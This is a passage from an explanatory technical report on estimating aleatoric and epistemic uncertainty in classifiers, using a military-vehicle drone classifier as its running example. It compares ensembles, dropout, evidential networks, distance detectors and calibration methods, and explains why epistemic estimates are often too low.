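The other reply is to choose the measure for the task. Bickford Smith and colleagues start from a decision and a loss, a number for how bad each outcome would be. Uncertainty is then the loss that a person should expect after making the best available choice. Suppose that reporting a civilian vehicle as military costs 10 units, and reporting a military vehicle as civilian costs 1. If p is the probability of "military", the uncertainty is

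h(p) = the smaller of 10(1 − p) and p

At a 60% probability of "military", reporting "military" has an expected loss of 4 and reporting "civilian" has an expected loss of 0.6, so "civilian" is the better report and the uncertainty is 0.6. This measure is highest at about 91%, where the two reports have equal expected loss, whereas entropy is highest at 50%. The decision is therefore hardest at a score that would look reassuring on an ordinary display.

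The same loss function also divides the expected loss into reducible and irreducible parts. Suppose further training would settle on one of the five current models, each with equal chance. For detection A, every model gives 0.60, so the expected loss would stay at 0.6 and none of it is reducible. For detection B, the expected loss would fall from 0.6 to 0.066, so 0.534 is reducible. In general, the division depends on the loss function, the learning method and the policy for collecting new data, all of which are explicit in the calculation.

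Familiar measures are special cases. Alamri and colleagues show that a logarithmic loss leads to entropy and mutual information, while a squared loss leads to variance. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty with Proper Scoring Rules* (Hofman and colleagues, 2024) belongs to the same line of work. The choice of loss explains the disputed property about equal gaps. Under squared loss, the pairs 0.4 and 0.6, and 0.8 and 1.0, both have an epistemic part of 0.01. The measures differ because the losses treat errors near certainty differently, so a designer who picks a loss has also picked the measure.

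The task-based reply therefore meets the objection that there are too many formulas, and it answers the theorem about reducibility by making the data-collection policy explicit. Kirchhof and colleagues similarly recommend defining the task first, then picking whichever estimates serve it. But under squared loss, complete ignorance still gets a reading of only 0.083, against 0.25 for an even split between 0 and 1, so accepting the reply means no longer requiring that complete ignorance get the highest reading. Someone also has to put numbers on the losses, which Bickford Smith and colleagues admit can be hard.

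Neither reply helps with the excavator, which all five models classify as military with 97% probability. Alamri and colleagues' decomposition has a third term, the gap between the average prediction and the truth, which captures the models' error on the excavator. Computing that term requires the true answer, which the drone does not have in flight.

There is also an older doubt about whether users need the two kinds of uncertainty separated at all. According to the earthquake-hazard guidelines, separating them makes communication easier, analysts more disciplined and results more complete, but a review panel, in a report published by National Academies Press, found no clear rationale for the separation in the guidelines. For the drone, the reason to separate them is that the operator has to choose between flying another pass and asking an analyst.

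### Sorting the drone's sources of error

The designer should begin by writing down everything that the system holds fixed. For the drone, the list might be:

- Sensors: one thermal camera.
- Features: the pixels of a single frame, without speed, route or earlier frames.
- Model class: one type of neural network, which engineers can retrain between flights but not replace.
- Labels: "military vehicle" and "civilian vehicle".
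- Actions: accept the label, order another pass, or send the image to an analyst.

The designer can then consider whether more correctly labelled images from the same camera would reduce each source of error. The error is epistemic if they would, and aleatoric if they would not because the image lacks the information. For aleatoric errors, the designer should note which permitted action, such as another pass, could supply the missing information. Some errors need a separate entry because the model class or the labels are wrong, which neither more images nor such an action would fix.

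| Source of error | Label for this system | What would reduce it | When the label changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor noise | Aleatoric | A lower pass | Partly epistemic if training lacked images this noisy |
| Occlusion | Aleatoric | A pass from another angle | Partly epistemic if training lacked half-hidden vehicles |
| Lookalike vehicles | Aleatoric if the pixels do not differ | A closer pass, or radar on a later design | Epistemic if the pixels differ but examples are few |
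| New vehicle type | Epistemic | An analyst now, labelled examples later | Separate entry if neither label fits |
| New terrain | Epistemic | Training images from that terrain | Aleatoric if warm ground hides the vehicle's heat |
| Mislabelled training set | Epistemic | Checking and correcting the labels | Looks aleatoric if the engineers take the labels as given |

A table of errors can't show why the classifier confuses two lookalike types. To find out, engineers can add training examples of both and watch the error rate. If it keeps falling, the confusion was epistemic. If it levels off, they should try a richer model before attributing the confusion to the camera, because the error rate of the single cut-off on length would level off too. Huang and Mayer's pairs of aircraft suggest that both outcomes are plausible.

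A new vehicle type may raise a problem that more examples cannot solve. If a civilian lorry has a rocket launcher under its tarpaulin, an engineer has no obviously correct label for it. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) uses the term *ontological uncertainty* for doubt about whether the categories, variables and type of model are adequate. The remedy is to change the list of labels, or at least to add one for "neither".

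Labelling errors are the hardest to classify, because their effect depends on their pattern. If annotators mislabel a random 10% of the images of an unmistakably military vehicle as civilian, every model in an ensemble that fits those labels perfectly will give "military" a probability of 90%. The entropy formula then gives 0.325 nats of aleatoric uncertainty and no epistemic uncertainty, although the vehicle is not ambiguous. *JUCAL* lists label noise under aleatoric uncertainty, which makes sense for someone who cannot recheck the labels, but the drone's engineers can. If the annotators had instead called every vehicle of one type civilian, the models would all give the same wrong answer, as they do for the excavator. More images from the same annotators would not help in either case.

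Any change to the fixed list means redoing the whole table. If the agent gained a radar, for example, it might be able to see through thin foliage by switching sensors, but almost every vehicle would at first be new to the radar's classifier.

If the classification of a row is still disputed, the designer can test whether it changes what the display recommends. *Robustness of RISMC Insights under Alternative Aleatory/Epistemic Uncertainty Classifications*, a study from PNNL, a US government laboratory, ran a similar test on a calculation of the pressure at which a component ruptures. The researchers moved uncertain inputs between the two categories and checked how robust each form of output for decision-makers was. The drone's designer could treat lookalikes as aleatoric in one run and epistemic in another, then compare the recommended actions. If the display recommends a closer pass both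 times, the disagreement doesn't affect the operator. If one run recommends referring the case to an analyst instead, the designer has to settle the question with more training examples before the display goes into use.

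## Choosing a method that produces two estimates

After sorting the drone's sources of error, the designer needs software that estimates both kinds of uncertainty for each detection. Processing time on the drone depends mainly on the number of forward passes, which are runs of a neural network from pixels to scores. If each pass takes 20 milliseconds on the drone's processor and passes run one after another, a method with one pass can process 50 images a second, while a method with 50 passes can process only one.

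### Ensembles

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues introduced deep ensembles in 2017, and they are still a common first choice. The method has four steps:

1. Train several networks, often five, for the same task, each from different random starting parameters.
2. Run every network on the new image.
3. Average their probabilities to get the displayed score.
4. Apply the entropy formula to get the aleatoric and epistemic parts.

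Five networks need five times the training and storage of one, and together they take 100 milliseconds to process each image. A ground station can usually handle this, but the drone would slow to ten images a second.

The size of the epistemic estimate depends partly on how engineers train the ensemble members. As *JUCAL* points out, members disagree more if each trains on a different random sample of the training images than if all train on the full set. Learning rate, batch size and regularisation strength also affect disagreement, and engineers usually choose these settings without considering that effect. If one ensemble gives 0.2 nats and another gives 0.4 for the same image, the difference may come only from the training settings.

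### Repeated passes with random dropout

Dropout switches off a random share of a network's units at each training step so that the network cannot rely on any single unit. Engineers normally turn it off after training. In 2016, Gal and Ghahramani proposed leaving it on, running the same network many times on one image, and treating the outputs as the predictions of an ensemble, so the entropy formula applies unchanged.

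Dropout needs no more training or storage than a single network, but it has to run many passes per image. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic–Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (Mukherjee, Bailleux and colleagues, 2026) used 50 passes when comparing dropout with an ensemble of five. Fifty passes would take the drone a full second per image. Engineers can avoid most of that time by using dropout only in the last layers, so that the earlier layers run only once, but this is the arrangement that stayed near chance in the radar ship tests.

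Dropout has two other limits. The network must have had dropout during training, as Grünefeld and colleagues note, so the method does not suit every existing classifier. The designer also sets the dropout rate, and at a rate of zero all the passes agree and the epistemic estimate falls to zero. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) includes a related design, EpiNet, which adds a small trainable network that shifts the raw scores according to a list of random numbers. Twenty lists produce 20 predictions, and the epistemic estimate is the mutual information between the random numbers and the predicted label.

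### Networks that predict their own noise

For a quantity such as range, the network in Kendall and Gal's 2017 paper outputs a best estimate μ and a noise variance σ². If the true range is y, the training loss is

(y − μ)² / (2σ²) + ½ ln σ²

Suppose the network's range estimates for hazy images are typically off by 50 m. The loss is 14.8 if the network predicts a σ of 10 m, 4.4 for 50 m, and 5.3 for 200 m. Because the loss is lowest when σ matches the actual error, the network learns how noisy each kind of image is without needing noise labels. For class labels, Kendall and Gal added random draws of the predicted noise to the raw scores and averaged the resulting probabilities.

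The noise output adds almost nothing to the 20 milliseconds, but it provides only the aleatoric part. Kendall and Gal obtained the epistemic part from the variance of the means across dropout passes, which adds back the time needed for repeated passes. A designer who needs only an error margin on the range to familiar vehicles can omit those passes, though the margin may be far too small for something like the half-size decoy.

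### Evidential networks

An evidential network produces a second-order distribution in a single pass. Instead of one probability per label, it outputs the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which describes how plausible each possible set of probabilities is. Following the recipe in *probly* (2026), the steps are:

1. Convert the raw score for each label into an amount of evidence that cannot be negative.
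2. Add 1 to each amount to get the Dirichlet parameters, α.
3. Divide each α by their sum, S, to get the displayed probabilities.
4. Compute the vacuity, which is the number of labels divided by S, as the epistemic estimate.

With no evidence, every α and the vacuity equal 1. As evidence accumulates, the vacuity falls toward zero. The table gives four invented outputs for the labels "military vehicle" and "civilian vehicle". The last column gives the standard deviation of the probability of "military" under the Dirichlet distribution.

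| Image | Evidence (military, civilian) | α | Displayed | Vacuity | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle in haze | 59, 39 | 60, 40 | 60% | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Unusual paint | 2, 1 | 3, 2 | 60% | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| No evidence at all | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 50% | 1.00 | 0.29 |
| Excavator | 96, 2 | 97, 3 | 97% | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The network can distinguish uncertainty caused by the haze from uncertainty caused by the paint, which a single percentage cannot do. It can still fail on the excavator, as in the last row.

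The entropy formula also works on a Dirichlet distribution. For the unusual paint, it divides the total of 0.673 nats into 0.583 aleatoric and 0.090 epistemic. The epistemic share is only 13%, although the vacuity is 0.40. Vacuity is not in nats, so it can't meaningfully be subtracted from the total.

For range, *Deep Evidential Regression* (2019) uses a related distribution with four parameters. One of them, ν, acts like a count of observations. The epistemic variance is the aleatoric variance divided by ν. If the aleatoric variance is 2,500 m² and ν is 5, the epistemic variance is 500 m².

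Evidential methods are attractive for small drones because they need only one trained network and one forward pass. Engineers can convert an existing design by changing its last layer and its loss function, but they have to retrain it.

### Does evidential training measure ignorance?

The main objection is that nothing in the training data tells the network how large its epistemic estimate should be. Suppose that the training set contains a group of nearly identical hazy images, 60% of them military, and that the network gives them all a 60% probability of "military". With the usual squared-error loss, the average loss per image over both labels is

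0.48 + 0.48 / (S + 1)

The loss is 0.560 when S is 5 and 0.485 when S is 100, and it keeps falling as S grows. The formula does not include the number of images in the group, so minimising the loss pushes evidence towards infinity, and epistemic uncertainty towards zero, whether the group has ten images or ten thousand.

To prevent this, engineers add a regulariser, a second term that pulls the Dirichlet distribution back toward a flat one. In the version that *Calibrated and uncertain?* (2025) describes, the term penalises evidence for every label except the correct one, with a weight that usually grows during training. If the prediction for the hazy images stays at 60%, the combined loss is lowest at an S of about 48 and a vacuity of 0.04 when the final weight is 0.01. When the weight is 0.1, it is lowest at an S of about 5.6 and a vacuity of 0.36. The larger weight makes the epistemic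 estimate for the same images almost nine times as large. Designers vary the weight this much in practice. For example, *probly* uses 1.0 for one standard image collection and 0.01 for another.

In *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, Bengs and colleagues (2022) require a loss to reward honest reports of epistemic uncertainty and to let that uncertainty vanish as the data grow without limit. They prove that averaging a standard loss over the predicted distribution does not meet both requirements, and they argue that adding a regulariser does not fix this. *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* (2024) found that two of the proofs about regularised losses wrongly use zero, instead of minus infinity, as the entropy of a distribution concentrated on one point. After the correction, the claim that too weak a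 regulariser also fails no longer holds, but the result for losses without a regulariser is unaffected.

*Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues, 2024) extended the analysis to regression and counts and concluded that the resulting epistemic measures are relative, not absolute. *Can we trust our models?* (2026) goes further, concluding that evidential learning in general is unsuitable for proper epistemic estimates. It adds that researchers have few tools for checking whether any method's epistemic estimates are calibrated.

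Defenders of evidential learning have two replies. *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* (2025) argues that the regulariser is meant to keep epistemic uncertainty high away from the training data. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026), a study of users' clicks, relays the second reply, which treats evidential learning as a useful heuristic rather than an exact measurement. Regularisation and early stopping can keep the distribution from collapsing to a point. *Possibilistic Predictive Uncertainty for Deep Learning* (2026) takes the criticism further and derives a new training objective for Dirichlet outputs from possibility theory, an alternative to probability for representing missing knowledge.

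The heuristic reply is reasonable for ranking. A vacuity of 0.36 may correctly put one image ahead of another in an analyst's queue, even though the number has no fixed meaning. But the engineers then have to choose the regulariser's weight and the alarm threshold by testing the network on vehicle types they kept out of training. Ensembles have a milder form of the same problem, since the disagreement among their members also depends on training settings.

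### Distance and density

Distance methods, like the one in the radar ship tests, usually work on the network's internal representation, the list of numbers that the last layers use to choose a label. To build a detector, engineers follow these steps:

1. Run the training images through the finished classifier and store their internal representations.
2. Compute the average representation for each label, along with how much each number varies.
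3. For a new image, measure the distance to the nearest average.
4. Raise an alarm if the distance exceeds a threshold set on familiar images.

A common choice is the Mahalanobis distance, which divides each difference by how much that number usually varies. If one internal number typically varies by 2 and another by 0.5, a difference of 2 counts as one unit in the first and four in the second. The full version also allows for correlations between the numbers. *Don't Collapse Your Features* states in its subtitle that a multi-scale version of this distance wins at detecting unfamiliar inputs.

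Density methods instead estimate how common images like the new one are in the training data. Hechtlinger and colleagues (2019) fitted a separate density model for each label and returned every label under which the input was common enough. One label is an ordinary identification, two labels mean the input is ambiguous, and an empty list means it resembles nothing in training. This method produces both kinds of warning without splitting a total uncertainty into two parts, but it needs a good density model, which is hard to fit with few examples.

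A Gaussian process, an older statistical model, accounts for distance from the training data in the prediction itself. For example, with one training example, a noise variance of 0.1 and a prior variance of 1, the epistemic variance is 0.09 at the example and 0.98 two length scales away. The noise variance is 0.1 at both points. The length scale determines how quickly similarity fades with distance, so whoever sets it decides what counts as far. Exact Gaussian processes also require a lot of computation with large training sets.

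A distance detector adds little computation for the drone. With 500 internal numbers and two labels, the full Mahalanobis calculation takes about half a million multiplications, compared with hundreds of millions for a typical small image classifier.

An input can be far from the training data and still have low epistemic uncertainty. Grünefeld and colleagues give the example of a linear classifier, which cannot have high epistemic uncertainty far from its boundary. Every plausible version of the model gives the same answer there. Whether that agreement is trustworthy depends on whether a linear classifier was a reasonable choice. A distance alarm could be useful for the excavator because it can flag unfamiliar inputs even when the models agree.

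### Calibrating the two parts together

Some of the newer proposals try to correct existing estimates. Dividing an ensemble's combined raw scores by one constant, the temperature, makes every prediction more or less confident together. *JUCAL* uses two constants. The first, c₁, rescales every member's raw scores and mainly changes the aleatoric part. The second, c₂, stretches or shrinks the members' differences from their average and mainly changes the epistemic part. A member's adjusted raw score is

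[average score + c₂ × (own score − average score)] / c₁

Suppose three members classify two images, and their raw scores for "military" exceed their scores for "civilian" by the gaps below. With c₁ = 1 and c₂ = 3, confidence falls only for the image on which the members disagree.

| Image | Original gaps | Original confidence | Adjusted gaps | Adjusted confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 3, 3, 3 | 95% | 3, 3, 3 | 95% |
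| Less familiar | 4, 3, 2 | 94% | 6, 3, 0 | 82% |

The algorithm tries many pairs of constants and keeps the pair with the lowest negative log-likelihood on labelled data outside the training set. The score is high when a model gives the right answer a low probability. The search took a few minutes on an ordinary processor.

The main tests used ensembles of fine-tuned language models on six text-classification tasks, each with the full data and with 10% of it. Compared with the best existing calibration methods, *JUCAL* reduced the negative log-likelihood by up to 15% and the number of candidate labels needed to cover the correct one by up to 20%. On most datasets, an ensemble of five models calibrated with JUCAL did better than ensembles of 50 that were uncalibrated or used one shared temperature, and took about a tenth of the computation to run. Further tests used standard image datasets.

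More training data should shrink the epistemic part, and it did in all six tasks for ensembles of 50. The aleatoric part showed no systematic decline. These results are encouraging, but the tests used large calibration sets and the paper describes itself as preliminary. The method cannot help with the excavator, because the disagreement there is zero and multiplying it by any c₂ gives zero.

### Gradient norms

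Grünefeld and colleagues get both estimates from one existing network without retraining it. After the forward pass, a backward pass computes how sensitive the displayed probability p is to small changes in each parameter. The epistemic estimate is the sum of the squared sensitivities, and the aleatoric estimate is p(1 − p).

The reasoning is that a prediction is uncertain if it is sensitive to parameters that the training data have not determined precisely. An exact calculation would require knowing how uncertain each parameter is and how these uncertainties are related. The method instead assumes that all parameters are equally and independently uncertain. Grünefeld and colleagues argue that guesses based on substitute data can distort the result more than this simple assumption does.

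The estimates were checked against a slow reference calculation on small artificial problems. For classification, the rank correlation with the reference epistemic values ranged from 0.44 to 0.99, where 1 means the same ordering. On a nonlinear regression problem it was 0.81, compared with 0.97 for a method that estimates the parameter uncertainties.

In their larger test, Grünefeld and colleagues checked whether the estimates could reveal wrong answers by four language models. On questions about common misconceptions, the two estimates together ranked a correct answer as more certain than a wrong one 63% of the time, better than every method they compared. On factual trivia, they did so 61% of the time, compared with 69% for asking the model to judge its own answer. The epistemic estimate alone was near chance on trivia, at 52%. The method ran 46 to 107 times faster than the alternatives,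 which generate several answers to each question. But the researchers say the results vary too much to be relied on for individual predictions.

Two properties limit its use on the drone. The epistemic estimate contains an unknown constant, so it cannot be meaningfully compared with the aleatoric estimate. The algorithm of Hoarau and colleagues chooses a remedy by making that comparison, so it could not use this estimate. With two labels, the sensitivity of p also contains the factor p(1 − p), which shrinks as p approaches 0 or 1. If the raw scores are equally sensitive, the epistemic estimate at 97% is about 1/68 of its value at 60%, so the excavator would probably get a low reading.

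### Sets of probabilities

Credal methods represent uncertainty with a set of probabilities instead of a distribution over them. Mukherjee and colleagues apply them to a network that first estimates properties people can understand and then uses those properties to choose a label. For a restaurant review, one property might be whether the service was good. A drone's network might use "has a turret" and "has civilian markings".

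Five small add-on modules, with different sizes and dropout rates, each estimate the probability of every property. The lowest and highest of these probabilities form an interval, and the variance of all five is the epistemic estimate. A separate output learns to predict how much human annotators disagree, and that prediction is the aleatoric estimate.

The probability intervals can also give a range for the score that determines the label. Suppose a vehicle's military score is 3 times the turret probability minus 2 times the markings probability, and a positive score means "military". If the intervals are 0.4 to 0.8 for the turret and 0.1 to 0.3 for the markings, the score lies between 0.6 and 2.2, so the label is "military" across the whole range. If the turret interval starts at 0.1 instead, the score can be as low as −0.3, so either label is possible.

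Mukherjee and colleagues tested the method on four text collections covering sentiment, emotion and toxicity. On restaurant reviews, the aleatoric estimate correlated at 0.785 with how often annotators marked a property as unknown, compared with 0.356 for the best competitor. The epistemic estimate correlated at 0.287 with the model's errors, compared with 0.189 for a comparable ensemble.

Most of the aleatoric gain comes from the annotators' labels. Without the separate output, the correlation fell from 0.785 to 0.356, the same as the best competitor's. A learned noise variance without annotator labels reached 0.523. This suggests that, whatever method it chooses, the drone project could benefit from having several analysts label the same images independently and training a small output to predict where they disagree.

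The epistemic estimate depended on variety among the modules. Giving all five the same dropout rate lowered the estimate's correlation with errors from 0.287 to 0.198. Using 15 modules instead of five raised the correlation only from 0.287 to 0.312. The modules share most of their parameters, which saves storage, but each still needs its own forward pass.

### The same disagreement under two deployment plans

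Alamri and colleagues derive the formulas from a choice of loss, an approach they call subjective risk decomposition, rather than adding another estimator. Their derivation also shows that the meaning of ensemble disagreement depends on what the engineers put on the drone.

Five models disagree by 0.609 nats on detection B, the vehicle in unusual paint. If the engineers will install only one of the five, this disagreement is uncertainty about which model the drone will have, and it is epistemic under the formula. If they install all five and always use the average, no choice of model remains, and the 0.609 nats become part of the combined system's entropy of 0.673, which researchers conventionally call aleatoric. The risk is the same in both cases. Disagreement can even be desirable in the second case, because averaging varied models can reduce error.

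The designer should therefore record whether the ensemble is the deployed classifier or only a test instrument. An operator still benefits from knowing that the five members disagree, regardless of which type of uncertainty that disagreement counts as.

The work is theoretical, but it can help in choosing a formula. Alamri and colleagues compare several measures of disagreement that look alike. Mutual information is always finite for a fixed list of labels, but its reversed form can become infinite if one member gives zero probability to a label and another does not. An infinite value would be awkward on a display.

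### Pairing a classifier with a familiarity detector

The designer can also get the two estimates from separate components instead of splitting one quantity. A plain classifier supplies its calibrated score, and a detector measures how familiar the image is. If the detector works, the drone would report 60% and "familiar" for the haze, 60% and "unfamiliar" for the unusual paint, and 97% and "unfamiliar" for the excavator.

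This arrangement does not assume that the two uncertainties add up to a total. Engineers can test and replace each part separately, and the detector can still flag an input that the classifier mislabels with high confidence. But if the detector uses the classifier's internal representation, it may fail on the same inputs. For example, a network that learned to recognise military vehicles by their tracks may place an excavator close to a tank in that representation. Taking the representation from a network trained for a broader task may help, but it requires a second pass.

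False alarms are another difficulty. Suppose the engineers set the threshold so that 5% of familiar vehicles trigger it, and the detector catches 75% of unfamiliar ones. On a flight that passes 200 familiar vehicles and four unfamiliar ones, the operator gets ten false alarms and three correct alarms.

A classifier can also have high epistemic uncertainty about a familiar image, for instance when its training data included two lookalike types but too few examples to tell them apart. The detector would mark the image as familiar, and the operator might blame the camera for the low score. "Unfamiliar" is therefore a more accurate name for the alarm than "epistemic uncertainty".

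### Comparing the methods for a small drone

The times below assume 20 milliseconds per forward pass and no parallel processing. A backward pass usually takes about twice as long as a forward pass.

| Method | Aleatoric estimate | Epistemic estimate | Training | Time per image | Suitability on board |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of five | Members' average entropy | Members' disagreement | Five networks | 100 ms | Selected images only |
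| Ensemble with *JUCAL* | Same, rescaled | Same, rescaled | Five networks and a short search | 100 ms | Same as the ensemble |
| Dropout, 50 passes | Average entropy of the passes | Disagreement between passes | One network | 1,000 ms | Too slow unless limited to the last layers |
| Predicted noise | Predicted variance | None | One network | 20 ms | Good for range to familiar objects |
| Evidential network | Average entropy under the Dirichlet | Vacuity | One network with a special loss | 20 ms | Fast, but the scale depends on the regulariser |
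| Gradient norm | p(1 − p) | Squared sensitivity to parameters | None beyond the classifier | About 60 ms | Needs extra memory, and the parts share no scale |
| Credal modules | Predicted annotator disagreement | Variance of five modules | One shared network and small modules | 100 ms | Saves storage, not time |
| Classifier with distance detector | Entropy of the score | Distance from training data, as a substitute | One network and stored averages | Just over 20 ms | Fast, but needs a tested threshold |

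For a drone that must process every frame, the classifier with a distance detector is the most sensible starting point. It is as fast as an evidential network, and the engineers can set its threshold without retraining the classifier. If the processor has time to spare, the drone can also run an ensemble on the few detections the operator selects. The ensemble shouldn't be limited to detections with low scores, because that would exclude the excavator, whose score isn't low.

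## Why the estimate of ignorance comes out too low

An ensemble run on selected detections will often give an epistemic estimate near zero, which can be wrong and could easily lead an operator to believe that the classifier knows this type of object. In detection C, for example, five models all called the excavator military. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2026) argue in *Position* that the common methods systematically underestimate epistemic uncertainty because they count one part of the model's ignorance as noise and omit another. The estimate also tends to shrink as networks grow, whether or not they have learned more.

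### Shared error counted as noise

The effect is easiest to see in range estimates. A network that predicts its own noise minimises (y − μ)² / (2σ²) + ½ ln σ², where y is the recorded range. Take a group of similar training images for which the network gives one μ and one σ². Setting the derivative of the average loss with respect to σ² to zero gives

σ² = average of (y − μ)²

The recorded range is the true range f plus measurement noise ε, which averages zero. Each squared difference is therefore

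(y − μ)² = (f − μ)² + 2(f − μ)ε + ε²

The middle term averages out, which leaves

learned variance = squared error of the best estimate + true noise variance

Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *One step closer to unbiased aleatoric uncertainty estimation*, derive this result and conclude that the popular training loss greatly overestimates aleatoric uncertainty. (The main text of Jiménez and colleagues has the recorded value in place of the true one, which would count the noise twice. Their appendix gives the correct form.)

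Suppose the noise variance is 1 m² and all five members of an ensemble place a certain kind of vehicle 2 m too far away. Each member learns a variance of 1 + 2² = 5 m². Their best estimates are identical, so the ensemble gives an aleatoric variance of 5 m² and an epistemic variance of 0, although four-fifths of the uncertainty comes from a mistake that better training could remove. If the members disagree a little, with errors of 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5 and 3 m, the aleatoric variance is 5.5 m² and the epistemic variance is still only 0.5 m².

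In the first case the total of 5 m² is correct, so a margin of ± 2.2 m on the screen would be accurate. The split is misleading, however, because a large aleatoric part suggests another pass or a better sensor when the designer needs a better model. Even the total is accurate only for errors that occur in the training data, where they affect the loss. The half-size decoy does not appear in that data, so neither part would include the error on it.

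Zhang and colleagues propose a correction that estimates the noise in each training value. With plenty of data and uniform noise, the correction subtracts the square of the average error from the learned variance. If every prediction were 2 m too far, it would reduce the learned variance from 5 to the true value of 1. But it would leave the variance at 5 if half the predictions were 2 m too far and half were 2 m too near, because those errors average zero.

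### A test with known noise

Jiménez and colleagues looked for the effect in an artificial problem, where they knew the noise exactly. The input x lies between 0 and 1, and the output is

y = sin(1 / (5(x + 0.16)³)) + noise with variance x⁴

Below x = 0.4, the curve goes through more than seven full oscillations with almost no noise (the standard deviation is 0.04 at x = 0.2). Above 0.4, the curve falls smoothly, but the standard deviation of the noise climbs to 1. Only about 18 of every 100 training inputs fall below 0.4, too few to trace the oscillations. A good method should therefore attribute most of the uncertainty below 0.4 to ignorance and most of the uncertainty above it to noise.

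An ensemble of ten networks missed the true curve on the left side and predicted far more noise there than there was, yet the networks' predictions hardly differed. With 100 training points, the ensemble's bias, which is the gap between its average prediction over many training sets and the true curve, was 0.147 across the test inputs. The squared bias was therefore at least 0.022, about three times the epistemic estimate of 0.007. With 500 points, the networks still overestimated the noise on the left, so their curve was still wrong, yet the epistemic estimate had fallen to 0.004.

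Jiménez and colleagues attribute much of the shared error to regularisation, which includes techniques such as early stopping, weight decay and dropout that keep a network from fitting chance patterns in a small training set. Regularisation makes separately trained networks more alike and can move all their predictions away from the truth. An epistemic estimate that measures only the differences between the networks then falls even as their shared error grows.

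The evidence from real data is weaker. The same researchers trained networks on 1% of a set of 1.2 million New York taxi trips. As a stand-in for the true noise, they used the estimate from five networks trained on all the trips. The small-data networks' noise estimates were further off where their predictions were more biased. Averaged over all test trips, however, the small-data ensemble's estimate of about 0.122 was off by only 0.0004. The comparison also leaves out any error that remains after training on all 1.2 million trips, because the stand-in contains that error too.

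### One training set, many random starts

Jiménez and colleagues use the term procedural uncertainty for the variation that comes from random choices in training, such as the starting parameters and the order of the images. A different collection of images would also have produced different networks, and they call that variation data uncertainty. The variance rule gives

full variance = average variance between random starts + variance between training sets

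An ensemble trained on one dataset estimates only the variance between random starts.

Suppose the engineers could have collected their training images in any of three weeks. Two networks trained on the first week's images put a vehicle at 798 and 802 m, two trained on the second week's put it at 818 and 822 m, and two trained on the third week's put it at 778 and 782 m. The variance within any one week is 4 m², but the weekly averages of 800, 820 and 780 m have a variance of 267 m². Engineers who have only the first week's images can measure the variance within that week but not the variance between weeks.

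To measure both terms in the artificial problem, Jiménez and colleagues drew 20 fresh training sets and trained ten networks on each, from different random starts. They used the variance across all 200 networks as the reference for judging the usual methods. The table gives average epistemic variance over the test inputs.

| Method | 100 training points | 500 training points |
|---|---|---|
| Reference, 200 networks | 0.041 | 0.013 |
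| Ensemble of ten | 0.007 | 0.004 |
| Ensemble, each member on a random 60% of the data | 0.006 | 0.003 |
| Dropout | 0.009 | 0.008 |
| Evidential network | 0.003 | 0.013 |
| Gaussian process | 0.008 | 0.008 |
| Variational inference | 0.079 | 0.009 |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 2.131 | 0.378 |
| Laplace approximation | 4.211 | 0.487 |

With 100 points, the ordinary ensemble's variance was about a sixth of the reference variance. It was much closer to the variation between random starts alone, which supports the researchers' explanation. But the data uncertainty that the ensemble misses may not explain the whole gap. Random starts accounted for the larger share of the reference variance at almost all test inputs, so an ensemble that captured them fully should have produced more than a sixth of it. The reference networks also trained for 500 passes through the data, while the ensembles trained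 for 50 to 500, which could explain some of the gap.

Giving each member a random sample of the training data, an obvious remedy, made no real difference here. Resampling only draws from examples the engineers already have, so it can't add an oscillation if none of them shows one.

Variational inference, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and the Laplace approximation all approximate the full range of parameters that fit the data. With 100 data points, they overestimated epistemic uncertainty, and two of them gave absurdly large values for a curve that stays between −1 and 1. Jiménez and colleagues attribute the high values to a failure to learn the function, so a large estimate isn't necessarily good either.

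The shortfall was smaller for the taxi trips. The researchers split the data into 100 separate training sets and trained five networks on each. The reference variance was 0.0129, of which 0.0096 came from random starts. The estimate from an ordinary ensemble was 0.0083, about a third below the reference.

### Larger networks, smaller estimates

Estimates of epistemic uncertainty can fall as a network grows, even though they should rise if the training data stay fixed, because a larger network has more ways to fit the same data. Fellaji and Pennerath (2024) report this in *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*. They trained ensembles of ten simple networks on handwritten digits and on small photographs of animals and vehicles, varying the size of the networks and the number of training images. On the digits, the epistemic estimate fell as the networks grew. On the photographs, it dipped for large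 networks with few training images, where they had expected a peak. Networks with dropout behaved much the same way. The larger networks were usually more accurate, so their accuracy did not reveal the problem.

In an ensemble of deeper networks, the epistemic estimate behaved as expected with 1,000 or more training photographs. With fewer, it fell as the training set got smaller, and it was about the same for photographs the ensemble classified correctly as for those it misclassified.

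The dip also affected the detection of unfamiliar inputs. Fellaji and Pennerath showed photographs of house numbers to the simple networks trained on pictures of animals and vehicles. Large networks with few training images assigned lower epistemic uncertainty to the house numbers than to new pictures of animals and vehicles. So did small networks with many training images, for reasons the researchers had not yet worked out. Large networks with plenty of data detected the house numbers as unfamiliar. Either failing combination is plausible for a drone, whose designer may use a small network that fits on board or a large one trained on few military images.

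*(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (Kirsch, 2024) attributes this shrinking of the estimate, called *epistemic collapse*, to averaging. Suppose that 60% of all the networks the engineers could train are certain that a vehicle is military, and the other 40% are certain that it is civilian. In a large ensemble of single networks, the expected variance between members is 0.24. If each member is instead the average of 100 networks, the expected variance is 0.24 / 100 = 0.0024. The displayed score stays near 60% and the total uncertainty stays near 0.24, so the other 0.2376 is counted as aleatoric, although no network has learned anything.

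Kirsch demonstrated this with networks fitted to four points from a sine curve. He kept the number of groups at ten and raised the number of networks in each from 1 to 64. Disagreement between the groups shrank, even far from the four points. He also combined 24 networks already trained on the photographs of animals and vehicles into larger and larger groups. Their ability to detect house numbers declined modestly, but he judged the decline enough to remove their advantage over an ordinary confidence score. This test also reduced the number of groups from 24 to 2, which lowers the estimate by itself, so the sine curve is the cleaner demonstration.

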